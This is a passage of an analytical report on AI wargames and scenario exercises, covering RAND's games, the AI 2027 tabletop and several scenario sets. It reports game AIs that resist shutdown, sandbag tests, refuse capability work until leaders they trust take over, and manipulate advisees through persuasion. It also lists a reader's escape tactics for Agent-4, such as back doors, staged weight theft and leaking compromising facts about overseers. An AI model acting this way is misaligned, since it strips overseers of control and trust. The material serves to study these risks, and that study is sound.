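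The facilitators of Intelligence Rising had also noticed that the side that was behind often attacked before its rival could deploy. The fact that people with government experience chose sabotage in a game by different designers adds some support to that pattern. But the scenario imposed the time pressure, and no Chinese player was there to retaliate. Players knew that China might respond, and several were willing to take the risk, but none of them had to play out the consequences.

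### Viral Uplift

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and specialists. The scenario concerns AI models that help people make new biological weapons. "Uplift" is the extra ability that an AI system gives somebody. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, which causes a pandemic while several governments and other groups are racing to get similar weapons.

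The scenario combined an accident with a race, and the two problems need different tools. A government can threaten to punish a state that uses a biological weapon, but the threat does not stop a laboratory from making a mistake. Players had to consider when they would escalate against the groups still trying to get such weapons, while the disease was spreading whatever they decided.

Players also disagreed about whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. If it is a force multiplier, people who could already make a weapon can now do it faster, and intelligence agencies can keep watching roughly the same laboratories and governments. If it is a game changer, people who could never have made a weapon now can, and agencies have no list of them. Players also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular dangerous groups. That choice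 depends partly on the first question, because agencies can only concentrate on dangerous groups if there are few enough to watch.

Restricting models to keep dangerous technology from terrorists may also keep it from drug companies. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND researcher Steph Guerra says that some of the technology behind AI's search for new medicines could be dangerous in the wrong hands. The players in Viral Uplift were divided over how to balance security against scientific and commercial progress. Guerra also said in August 2026 that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very quickly but that most of the dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. In the scenario, AI has advanced beyond that point.

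The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which means spotting an unusual disease soon after it starts to spread. They could agree on this without settling their other arguments, because early warning helps whether a virus comes from a terrorist, a careless laboratory or a bat, and whether AI is a multiplier or a game changer. The setting probably helped too, because a briefing that begins with a virus already spreading makes players wish they had detected it sooner. A committee that met a year before the release might have put more effort into preventing it.

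### The FlowGPT exercises in Europe

The players with the most direct government experience took part in three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that each exercise had fifteen to twenty senior officials, or 45 to 60 in all. RAND Europe organised the exercises with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The organisers drew on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on those risks. The officials played members of their country's Cabinet, so most were playing a role more senior than their own.

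In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government has publicly backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had to decide whether to act against a company that their government had promoted as a national champion. Doing so would mean admitting a failure of oversight and damaging an asset the country had paid for.

In the first turn, the Cabinet at least has a company to act against. People normally use a model like FlowGPT by sending requests to its developer's computers, so the developer can refuse dangerous requests, close suspicious accounts or limit the service to customers it has checked. A government that pays the developer can press it to do these things. All these measures have drawbacks, and criminals will get round some of them, but they apply to everyone who uses the service.

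The second briefing introduces a competitor that can do everything FlowGPT can and has few safeguards. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, run it on their own computers and pass on copies. The developer doesn't see what those users ask for and can't cut them off. Even if the developer agreed to withdraw the model, copies would remain in use.

Shamir and colleagues conclude that the new rival model eliminated the leverage the Cabinet had in the first turn. If the Cabinet ordered FlowGPT's developer, the national champion, to restrict access, criminals could switch to the rival at no loss, while the developer would lose its honest customers. The officials also learned which parts of their advice had depended on the developer's cooperation. Warning the developer would not help against an attacker using the rival model, but better protection for hospitals or power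 stations still would.

The officials proposed measures to protect vulnerable systems, from limiting access to the AI model to staging mock attacks on critical services. But they had no overall picture of how exposed those services were, so they could not decide which to protect first. They thought specific, practical advice to the organisations most at risk was more useful than a general public warning or silence. They were less sure what to tell other countries. Sharing intelligence only with a few trusted allies would protect the sources, but copies of the model could spread to any country, so a wider group, perhaps including adversaries, might need to know about the threat.

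Shamir and colleagues also report that international negotiations were too slow for the crisis. This is the judgement of officials who know how slow such talks are. The exercise did not test it, because they were all playing the Cabinet of one country. The players also saw an opportunity, since a crisis brings money, attention and political will that a prepared government can use for lasting improvements.

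### How many runs there have been

RAND runs its Day After AGI exercises on a platform it calls Infinite Potential. By October 2025, Girven had counted 52 runs totaling more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to thirteen or fourteen players per two-hour session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* gives the current total only as "hundreds".

The after-action reports cover some of these runs by scenario and others by theme. RAND's report on loss of control covers five scenarios. Its *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers games held in Europe or with European scenarios, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers foreign attempts to exploit domestic unrest over AI. The newest RAND report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, is from November 2026.

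| Subject of the report | Runs | When |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Before mid-October 2025 |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Two months from spring 2025 |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | 2025 |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Before April 2026 |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 |
| Loss of control, five scenarios | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 |
| European games | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 |
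| Economic Crisis, and Business and Civil Society | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 |

The runs add up to 102, but the true figure is probably lower because Cyber Surprise and the Business and Civil Society scenario each appear in two reports, which may count some of the same sessions twice. The FlowGPT exercises are separate. If "hundreds" means at least 200, these eight reports describe at most about half of the runs.

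RAND has also changed how it turns notes into findings. For Robot Insurgency, analysts who had watched the sessions reviewed the notes themselves. For the economic report, notetakers filled in a standard template, an internal AI tool combined the results, and people then checked them for accuracy and completeness. This makes 26 sessions manageable, but it might favour points that came up often over a good objection that one player raised once, unless the reviewers watched for such objections.

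### What the players could not find out

Attribution, or working out who was responsible for an attack, repeatedly delayed the American committees. In Robot Insurgency, almost every other decision depended on it. Players who suspected China wanted to treat the attack as an act of war and move forces to deter China around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted China to join a coalition against them, and if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. Washington could not easily confront China while asking for its help. The players in Cyber Surprise never learned whether they were facing the Chinese state, an AI that had escaped its operators' control or someone else, and those in Societal Warfare struggled to identify a culprit in time for the answer to be useful.

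Officials can get around the problem by taking steps that make sense regardless of who is guilty. The Robot Insurgency players called these "no-regret" responses, which included strengthening the defences of critical services and military communications, and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered. Early warning in Viral Uplift is appealing for the same reason. These measures reduce the damage, but they leave open whether to confront China or cooperate with it.

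The repeated call for better attribution is partly a result of how RAND writes its scenarios, because players will ask who the culprit is if the briefing doesn't tell them. Smith and colleagues suggest a check, which is to run Robot Insurgency again with players who can identify the attacker quickly. If those groups still can't agree on a response, attribution was not the main obstacle.

FlowGPT's players didn't have this difficulty, since they knew that criminals were behind the attacks and which model they were using. But they struggled to decide whether the attacks were a crisis at all. Criminals attack computer networks every day, and AI might only mean more attacks. The officials hadn't agreed on the point at which an increase becomes a national emergency, so they spent time discussing what they were facing when they could have been responding. They asked for the government to set escalation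 thresholds in advance.

The economic games led RAND to make a similar proposal, that lawmakers approve emergency spending powers beforehand, to take effect once job losses pass a set level. This is easier to arrange for jobs than for cyberattacks, because governments already publish employment figures. A threshold for AI-enabled attacks would require counting them and establishing that AI was involved, and victims often don't know how an intruder got in. A threshold based on what a model can do would require testing the model.

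The players often had to depend on the developer for information. In Two Moonshots, the only evidence that a company had reached AGI was the company's own claim. In the FlowGPT exercises, the government relied on voluntary risk assessments from a firm that stood to lose from unfavorable results. The Cyber Surprise committee knew too little even about American systems. After the economic games, RAND recommended that the government learn to evaluate advanced models itself instead of relying on the laboratories' reports.

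Players in different countries, facing quite different emergencies, wanted much the same thing. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because RAND used the same method for all the exercises and its notetakers were listening for missing capabilities each time. Still, it is hard to see how any of these committees could have made a good decision without knowing what the AI could do.

That knowledge is hard to get. The Robot Insurgency players pointed out that most people with the necessary skills work for AI companies, so the government might have to form partnerships with the firms it wants to check. Shamir and colleagues suggest giving funding and government contracts to developers who share information. This would have worked on FlowGPT's developer, but not on the maker of the open-weight rival, who never sought government money.

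The United States has a similar gap outside the exercises. According to PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*, the government's programme for testing AI models is voluntary, and officials told the companies that it would not include open-weight models.

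## What happens when someone plays the AI?

A briefer tells RAND's committees about a dangerous AI, and players in Intelligence Rising learn from a dice roll whether their AI was safe. The nonprofit behind *AI 2027* runs a tabletop exercise in which one participant plays the AI and pursues its goals while the others try to work out what those goals are.

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the team has run the exercise more than 30 times. Players have included congressional staff, journalists, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A session takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. Players take roles such as the US president, the Chinese leadership and the head of the leading AI company, and a facilitator from the project guides the session.

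Play starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story. An American company has just built an AI that outdoes the best human programmers. China has stolen its weights and is running its own copy, and both copies are speeding up AI research. The designers chose this moment because they think it is the last one they can forecast with much confidence. They doubt that governments will intervene on a large scale before a company has automated its research, or that any company will soon be secure enough to keep China out. After that point they expect governments to consider extreme measures, and they leave those decisions to the players.

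The designers also fix the speed of progress. Each round lasts about half an hour and represents a few months, during which the AI gets better at many tasks, including training its own successors, at the pace described in *AI 2027*. Players can try to halt this progress, but the game excludes the possibility that it would be slow without their intervention. Most sessions end with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Every session includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war.

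### Goals that the other players cannot see

Steven Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI in a session with about a dozen people. In his account, published in June 2025, he recalls that one man played the entire AI safety community.

Adler first rolled dice for the AI's values. The designers use dice because they believe, as Adler does, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so a developer may or may not get an AI that shares human values. Adler's unlucky roll gave him an AI that wasn't evil but was to put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if the two conflicted.

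An AI with those values has no reason to hurt anybody until somebody threatens to switch it off or replace it. Until then, it can be as helpful as a safe AI. Someone playing a villain in an ordinary role-play usually lets the other players see it, but someone playing this AI does better by being patient.

In Intelligence Rising, the safety roll comes only after a team deploys its system, so no one can look for warning signs beforehand. When someone plays the AI, its goals exist from the start, and the other players can question, test and restrict it while they still have time.

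The human players can find it hard to judge from a safety test whether their AI is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended. For example, suppose the dice make the AI aligned half the time. An aligned AI passes the test 95 per cent of the time, and a misaligned AI that pretends well passes 90 per cent of the time. A pass then raises the chance that the AI is aligned from 50 to only 51 per cent. If misaligned AIs were clumsier and passed just 30 per cent of the time, a pass would raise it to 76 per cent. So the test's value depends on how well a misaligned AI can pretend, which the humans don't know.

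In other sessions, the AI player has rolled for a goal from a wider range, some aligned, some misaligned and some a mix of both. The designers choose the goals and their odds, so how often the AI turns out to be misaligned reflects their opinion, and only what players do after the roll can surprise them.

### When Washington wants to pause, and when Beijing does

One player has described two games with different governments in charge of the effort to stop. The player's notes, written the same day, mostly cover the second game. They leave out the other players' names and even the player's own role, under a rule that protects people's identities.

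In the first game, called Plan A, the US government was more worried about AI and more competent than the player expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second game, called Optimal China, the Chinese government was the worried and competent one instead, and it was unwilling to accept either a catastrophe or American dominance of AI. The other human players behaved as they expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

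The player attributes the difference to what each government would get without a deal. Without one, the United States probably wins the race, at some risk that the AI takes over. If Washington offers to pause, China will accept almost any terms that give it a share of the future. If Beijing makes the same offer, Washington has to give up a likely victory, and China has nothing of equal value to give in return. Even if China led the world in safety and spent everything it had on closing the gap in computing power, it might still be unable to persuade a stubborn American government. In the game it couldn't even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

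Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, thought China could have played more boldly and pushed for a deal earlier. But the game started only about nine months before superintelligence, and each round covered a few months, so players had very few turns for diplomacy.

Two games aren't enough to show how much the choice of government mattered. Each game had a different AI player, and the AI's goals may have been friendlier in one than in the other. The American players in Optimal China were also supposed to act as they thought the real government would, so Washington's refusal came partly from their expectations. Even without the games, the bargaining argument holds wherever the side that wants to stop is behind and the side that is ahead would rather accept the risk of continuing.

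The AIs in Optimal China won largely by persuasion, at a stage when they were very good at it but not yet better than the best humans. Once AI advice was good enough, everyone with influence needed an AI adviser to keep up with the others. The AIs then used every quarrel between people to advance their own goals. The player worries most about an AI that obeys its developer's specification, the document setting out how it should behave, and lets people correct it. If that AI also advises the people who write the specification, they may gradually rewrite it to suit the AI, without the AI ever having to disobey anyone.

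American companies in the game ran safety tests but missed that their AI wanted power. The AI observed some ethical limits, and the tests mainly looked for outrageous behaviour that it would have avoided anyway. The player knows of no good tests for power-seeking or persuasion, because realistic test situations are hard to build.

Following the specification also raised the question of whom the AI should obey. The players used OpenAI's published specification as their reference, which they read as requiring AIs to put principles such as human rights first, then the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before anyone uses it. When a power struggle broke out inside an American AI company, it mattered who was physically at the computers writing those instructions. AIs with different system prompts also came into conflict with one another.

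A reader of the report doubted that so few AIs could represent the real world. Today one model runs as thousands or millions of copies, and the reader expects most of their goals to come from the instructions each user or company adds. On this view, a game with one to four sets of instructions leaves out most of what matters. A participant replied that computing power is very unevenly spread. In the game, the copies in OpenAI's data centres, all with much the same instructions, made up 20 per cent of the world's AIs at first and slightly more than half at one point. The five largest factions had around 90 per cent of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. The public's AIs were as capable as the best during one phase but didn't change the outcome. This is a fair defence of the simplification, as long as computing power stays that concentrated.

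### AIs that refused to work

Online discussions also include accounts of odd sessions, usually a few sentences long and sometimes second-hand. People are likely to remember and retell the surprising ones, so these accounts show what can happen in the game but not how often.

In one session, according to someone who helped run it, all the AIs were misaligned, and they declined to improve themselves rapidly because they didn't think they could control the resulting superintelligences. A misaligned AI has the same problem as its makers, since a more capable successor might not share its goals.

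The people discussing this session disagreed about whether real AIs would hold back. People are willing to race partly because they doubt the danger is real, and a smarter AI might doubt it less. But an AI can also reason that if it refuses, a rival company's AI will go ahead. Training may encourage it to believe whatever makes it a productive researcher, including that its successor will turn out fine. And if the alignment problem is only slightly too hard for people, an AI slightly better than people might solve it and then go ahead. Another participant replied that a company would have told its AI to make systems more capable, so an AI that stopped to solve alignment instead would already have accepted the case for holding back.

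Somebody else passed on a secondhand story about a game in which the Western AI was aligned, but the other players didn't know. Whenever the Western governments tested its capabilities, it announced that it was "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming. The other Western players were horrified and assumed that it was working against them. After the game, the AI player explained that it had been trying to make the arrival of AGI go smoothly. The other players' alarm was reasonable, though mistaken in this case. Under the invented odds above, an aligned AI fails the safety test 5 per cent of the time and a misaligned one 10 per cent, so one in three AIs that failed would be aligned.

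The third story comes from a participant whose game had a similar AI. It cared about human flourishing, as its specification required, but after the Trump administration took over the company in the game, it distrusted the people in charge. It refused to do any more work on capabilities until the company put people it trusted in power, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. The participant thinks the session was unrealistic because the AI began with an optimistic mixture of values. Even so, the humans lost control of an AI that had roughly the goals its developers had intended. If it had obeyed, the people it distrusted would have kept control of it.

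### How can a person play something cleverer than people?

Adler points out that by the later rounds, the AI he is playing should be far smarter than he is, and a real superintelligence would probably have better plans than his. If the humans win, they may only have beaten a person who was tired after an afternoon of play.

A reader put a specific version of this objection to the designers. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a company discovers that its AI, Agent-4, is misaligned and locks it out of the memory that its copies share. The reader asked why Agent-4 would let that happen. It could have hidden a back door in the company's network or a mechanism that would release it if anyone shut it down, let a competitor steal its weights in what looked like an ordinary burglary, or leaked embarrassing facts about the cautious people on the committee deciding its fate.

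A member of the team replied that Agent-4 might be excellent at AI research and still poor at office politics, that the committee might make its decision where Agent-4 couldn't see it, and that trying to escape would be very risky. The reader wasn't satisfied, because Agent-4 ran the company's cyber security and engineers would have had to plan and test the lock without its noticing. The team member then called the objection the best they had received so far. They admitted that none of these strategies, which one careful human reader had thought of at leisure, had come up in the wargames, perhaps through "lack of imagination on the part of our players".

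A facilitator can make up for some of this. If the AI player wants to break into a network, the facilitator can rule that it succeeds, even if no one knows how. That works less well for strategy, because the skill is in choosing what to attempt. Giving a club chess player an extra queen will help them win, but it won't show which moves a grandmaster would make.

The error can also favour the AIs. The player who described Optimal China wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the games. Someone playing an AI that is talking to a president only has to say that the AI is convincing, and if the facilitator and the other players accept it, persuasion becomes as reliable as a dice bonus. This may partly explain why the AIs won so easily.

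Another proposal is to let an online audience play the AI. A large group could discuss more options and act on more fronts than the few people playing a government, so the AI side would be faster and better informed than its opponents. But the players would still be human, and they would need a way to agree on a plan before the round ended.

In one role-playing game, which began as a project at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people entering the field, all the players control the AI together. It is an AGI built to play games, and it finds itself in an unfamiliar one where it scores points for expressions of human happiness. It must maximise the score, whether or not anybody is happy. A web tool keeps track of time, dice and the AI's long computations so that the players can concentrate on planning. Several people plan for the AI, and its goal is literal enough that they can't easily replace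 it with a film villain's. This matters because, as one commenter on AI role-plays warned, such games tend to drift towards human-like characters and a fun story, away from what is likely.

### The megagame and a game about animals

A megagame is a wargame for dozens of people in many teams. D. Scott Phoenix's The Endgame, which about 40 people tried out in Berkeley, California, had three rounds and teams for AI companies, governments, investors, the public and the AI. No rule limited how much a team could attempt in a turn. The three players who made up the public complained for two rounds and then launched a coup against the US government, but the game never resolved it.

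Some testers didn't know whether the AI team was supposed to be a superintelligence with its own aims or criminals using AI models whose safeguards they had broken. Other teams would need different plans for each. They could arrest criminals or bargain with them through ordinary channels, but none of the players had practised the response a superintelligence would need.

A game designer who took part has proposed a version in which the AI players begin as spectators and gain powers as companies build better models. Only the AI players would know how capable they had become. At the highest level, they would be almost impossible to stop unless everyone else united against them. The designer thinks an even contest from the first turn would be dull and unlike the real danger. In one version of the rules, all the human teams lose if the AI team reaches its goal. This gives them a reason to cooperate,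 but they also know from the start that the AI is an enemy. The AI Futures Project's hidden roll leaves players unsure whether it is, which is harder to play and closer to what a real company would face.

*AGI Animals Wargame* describes how Sentient Futures, a group concerned with the welfare of animals and other beings that can feel, adapted the AI Futures Project's exercise. The group ran the original once unchanged, then wrote its own scenario, set in January 2029. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement played it in Warsaw, in four rounds over three hours. They played governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, campaigners, funders and the media. The organisers do not list the AI as a role.

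Campaigners in the game organised a strike by vegan staff at an AI company against the use of its technology in animal farming, and for a while it worked. After the second round, players were told that American companies had built AGI. This made the staff replaceable, and the US government ordered the company to fire them. The organisers don't mention anyone doubting that the AGI would do the strikers' jobs as its owners wished. A player in the AI's role could have raised that doubt.

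The organisers say the results were limited by how well the players could think like their characters. Every run moved towards a war between the United States and China, and the organisers would require more of the actions to be about animals next time.

### Language models in the AI's seat

A language model could play the AI. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?*, a news round-up in the newsletter Wargaming Weekly, includes a matrix game called "An AI playing an AGI". Matrix games suit a language model because players make and defend their moves in words. A model can also produce many arguments quickly without tiring, which gives the other players some feeling of facing an opponent with more time to think than they have.

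A language model that plays the AI fluently is not necessarily a better strategist than a human player, however. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that rebel, so a model told to play an AGI might act out those stories. It might equally play a helpful AI because its developer trained it to be helpful. Either way, players would learn little about what an AGI would do, and the umpire would need to judge whether the model's plans were good or only well written. Organisers could give the model secret goals, as they do with a human playing the AI, and compare how the two pursued them.

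In *Help the AI 2027 Team Make an Online AGI Wargame*, the AI Futures Project looked for a developer to build a version of its wargame that it hopes millions of people will play. Language models could play the other characters, so nobody would need to facilitate. A person who chose to be president would presumably face language models playing both the AI and the other human leaders. One commenter urged the team to allow any mixture of people and models from the beginning. This would let the organisers run the same scenario with a person as the AI and then with a model, and see whether the other players fared any differently.

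## How do groups write AI futures as stories, and how accurate have the stories been?

The AI Futures Project's game begins partway through a story that the project wrote using a method other groups can copy. The writers start from the present and describe the next few months, or the next year, in concrete detail. They then treat that period as if it had happened and write the one after it. Critics point out whatever they find implausible, and the writers revise. If two outcomes seem likely, the story can branch.

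### One period at a time

AI Impacts, a small think tank that tries to forecast the future of AI, described an early method for writing such stories in its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021). Somebody drafts a vignette, asks for comments on its realism, and revises it, repeating the last two steps until few objections remain. AI Impacts wanted to check whether abstract claims, such as that AI could cause human extinction or that some arrangement would keep people safe, still seem plausible when made concrete.

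*Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021), which announced a workshop in June 2021, gives examples of useful criticism of a story. One is "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" Another is to ask a writer whose story has twenty nations promising not to build AI agents why they would promise that, and how. Both questions are about how people would respond, which is easy to leave out of a forecast, since people can discuss when AI will automate research without mentioning a government.

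Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 looks like" for that workshop and published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote it one year at a time, from 2022 to 2026, assuming that each year's events had happened before he described the next. At several points he kept an event that seemed implausible to him because he couldn't think of a more plausible one. He never published the chapter for 2027, but in his unfinished draft AI systems take over.

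One reader of the 2021 story noticed that writing a chapter for every year could bias a story's pace. A writer will probably put enough events into each chapter to make it satisfying, so if each chapter covered two years instead, the same writer might tell much the same story at half the speed. A workshop could test this by asking half its writers to cover two years per chapter and the other half to cover one.

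Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes a more structured session in *Scenario forecasting workshop*. Participants wrote a story in five stages, from the present to superintelligence, then reviewed one another's stories in groups of three, asking questions such as "If this story came true as far as stage three, when would you expect superintelligence?" The answers help show whether two people disagree about what will happen next year or only about what it would mean. Nearly all of the 23 people who answered a survey thought the day had been worthwhile, but they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. Much of the benefit may come from having to write a story down, with or without a group.

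*AI 2027* was written one period at a time, from the period up to mid-2025 through to an ending. Its authors scrapped that draft and repeated the process. They say they had no particular ending in mind. In the first ending they finished, the leading company keeps racing. They then wrote a second branch from roughly the same premises because they wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. They chose the outcome in advance only for the second ending, though the two look symmetrical on the website.

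AI 2027's account of 2025 and 2026 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The team expected AI to start speeding up AI research substantially after that, which makes trends a poorer guide, and thought events in 2027 could plausibly happen five times faster or slower than described. The later chapters depend much more on judgement, including what the team had learned from its tabletop exercises. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

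### A story has to name who decides

The mid-2026 chapter of *AI 2027*, "China Wakes Up", begins with China holding about 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI and its best company, called DeepCent in the story, about six months behind the American leader. A forecaster could stop there, but a storyteller also has to say what China does about it, and therefore who in China does it.

In the story, the General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party has long preferred manufacturing to software and distrusts software companies, but hawks in the party persuade him that he can no longer ignore the AI race. He begins to nationalise AI research. Companies have to share what they know, the best researchers gradually join a group led by DeepCent, and the state builds an enormous data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The intelligence agencies then have to choose between stealing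 the American company's current model and waiting for a better one, since they may get only one chance.

Someone who knows Chinese politics can dispute each of these sentences, asking whether he would change his mind so suddenly or whether the companies would comply. A graph of Chinese computing power would not prompt either question. The prediction is also easy to check later, and so far it looks wrong. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concluded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that China did not seem to have "woken up", because they would probably have heard if the party had merged the country's AI projects.

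Later stories from the same project change the decision-makers. Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which the AI Futures Project published in January 2026, keeps the dates of *AI 2027*. Its two main changes are that two American rivals are only a month behind the leader and that the misaligned AI, Agent-4, resists being shut down. The second change answers the reader who had asked why Agent-4 would let its makers lock it out. Agent-4 handles much of the company's security, and it lets the next Chinese attempt to steal its weights succeed. The stolen copy then allies with China's own AI. Keeping the dates fixed makes it easier to see which differences follow from the new assumptions, though the writer still chooses what follows.

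AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and subtitled "Plan A", instead describes what its authors think governments should do. The United States and China strike a deal that each can verify, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One reader praised the detail but listed unstated political assumptions. In the scenario, American leaders have accepted by 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy and China policy are the same problem. The government also leaves the AI companies in private hands, although the reader thought that taking them over would be popular and legally possible. A plan can be good even if nobody follows it, but one that depends on politicians thinking like its authors needs to explain how they come to do so.

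### Fiction for armies and contests

Armed forces and universities also commission stories about future threats, usually without asking the writers to predict anything. None of Admiral Nimitz's players had imagined the kamikaze attacks. Hiring novelists is one way to bring in people with different imaginations.

The Red Team at France's defence ministry, a group of about ten authors, illustrators and other specialists, began work in 2020 and wrote stories about invented threats for the years 2030 to 2060. In one scenario, people displaced by climate change form a pirate nation. In another, people live inside "safe spheres", personalised versions of reality, and the army struggles to evacuate a city whose residents no longer perceive the same events. The ministry published some of the scenarios and kept others secret, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the stories changed any plans.

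The American writers P. W. Singer and August Cole call their approach "useful fiction". Their novel *Ghost Fleet* (2015) is about a war between the United States and China, and *Burn-In* (2020) follows an FBI agent who works with an intelligent robot. Both have hundreds of endnotes citing real technology and research. The notes can persuade a sceptical officer that each device is possible, but they do much less to show that the events would happen together or that people would behave as the characters do.

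The Threatcasting Lab at Arizona State University, which grew out of the futurist Brian David Johnson's work, collects many short stories rather than commissioning a single long one. Participants hear from experts, then split into small groups. Each group invents a person in a particular place who faces a threat about ten years from now, describes what happens to them, and works backwards to what might have prevented it. The groups separate what an organisation can control from warning signs it can only watch for. Analysts then look for themes that recur across groups. A theme may recur because the threat is likely, or because every group heard the same experts.

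The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, ran a worldbuilding contest in 2022 to collect hopeful stories. It offered up to $100,000 in prizes for a description of 2045, including a timeline and short stories about daily life. The rules required a world where AGI had existed for at least five years, there had been no major war or global catastrophe, and the future looked bright. Entrants therefore had to assume that AGI would be controlled. The organisers did ask them to explain how their world had kept AGI safe, which made the assumption explicit, but an entrant who concluded that no plausible explanation existed could not win by writing that.

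### Sets of contrasting futures

A single story can make one future feel inevitable. Since Shell's oil scenarios, planners have tried to avoid this by writing several alternative futures, and three recent sets of AI scenarios contain five each.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, gives each of its five scenarios two endings. The team started with 25 factors that could change policy and cut them to nine that seemed reasonably independent, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether many countries sign a binding safety agreement. They treated each factor as a yes-or-no question, which gave 512 possible combinations of answers. They discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten types, and asked outside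 experts to look for gaps.

Most of the judgement went into deciding which combinations to discard. Some contradict themselves. For example, one developer can hardly be a year ahead of everyone else while America leads China by less than a year, unless countries have pooled their work under a treaty. Other exclusions are open to argument. The Centre for Future Generations ruled out an all-out race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because it thought governments would not otherwise see AI as urgent enough to race. But governments can also race because they mistakenly expect a breakthrough. The team also dropped futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It acknowledged that these were not unlikely, but preferred the misuse cases because policymakers need to prepare for them. The share of the ten endings that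 contain a disaster is therefore not an estimate of how likely a disaster is.

The team reasoned that if AI does not speed up its own development, the systems will be less capable and less independent, and a method for keeping them aligned will matter less. It therefore mostly excluded loss of control to a misaligned AI from the slower futures before writing the stories.

In "Plateau", one of the five scenarios, which the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes in detail, companies run out of good training data, investors lose interest, and progress has flattened by late 2026. Progress did not flatten. Including the scenario was not a mistake, because it was meant to mark one extreme of what might happen, but a ministry that had planned mainly for it would have been poorly prepared.

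The exercise that CIGI held with Canada's Privy Council Office in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 used fewer factors. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives received a background paper based on three: how fast AI improves, how many developers are at the frontier, and how reliably people can control the systems. Because controllability was one of the factors, the organisers had to describe what happens with and without it. In the table, ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

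| Scenario for 2030 | Can people control the AI? | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stall | Better than now | Misuse | Promote adoption, strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious precipice: advanced AI short of AGI | Mostly | People gradually lose their role in decisions | Manage disruption, coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition: two or more ASIs | Yes | War at machine speed | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
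| Hyperpower: one ASI | Yes | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that ASI serves everyone |
| Rogue ASI | No | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent uncontrollable ASI |

In the third and fourth rows, people successfully direct a superintelligence, and the danger comes from what they use it for, so controlling the AI is not enough for safety. The set leaves out the case where AI of roughly today's ability is badly controlled, which officials may well face first.

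In *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, Aldane (2026) reported in July that Britain's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, had published its own five scenarios to help officials develop "more robust" policy. Officials stress-test a policy by asking whether it would still work in each scenario. The office's earlier set, which looked ahead to 2030, ranged from a future in which AI disappoints to one in which highly capable systems behave unpredictably. The Centre for Future Generations noted that this set also came from combining the possible values of several factors.

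Nobody can grade a set of five scenarios like a forecast, because one of them is bound to be closest and the writers never said which. A set fails if reality falls outside all five, or if a policy works in every scenario only because they all share an assumption that turns out to be false.

### The 2021 story against events

People have graded both of Kokotajlo's stories for accuracy. In the first outside check, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader extracted 35 predictions from the chapters for 2022 to 2024 and spent about an hour grading them, mostly by intuition.

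| Chapter | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

By these yearly figures, 54 per cent of the story's 35 claims were right and 20 per cent were wrong, and accuracy fell as the story moved further from 2021. The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, has graded 69 of its own short forecasts, most of them for the following year, and counts 48 per cent as right and 33 per cent as wrong. The story's record looks better, but the two aren't equivalent. The survey's forecasts are meant to be ones that events can clearly refute, whereas the story's claims include "the hype is building". In the story's favour, Kokotajlo was looking up to three years ahead and described it as one way things might go.

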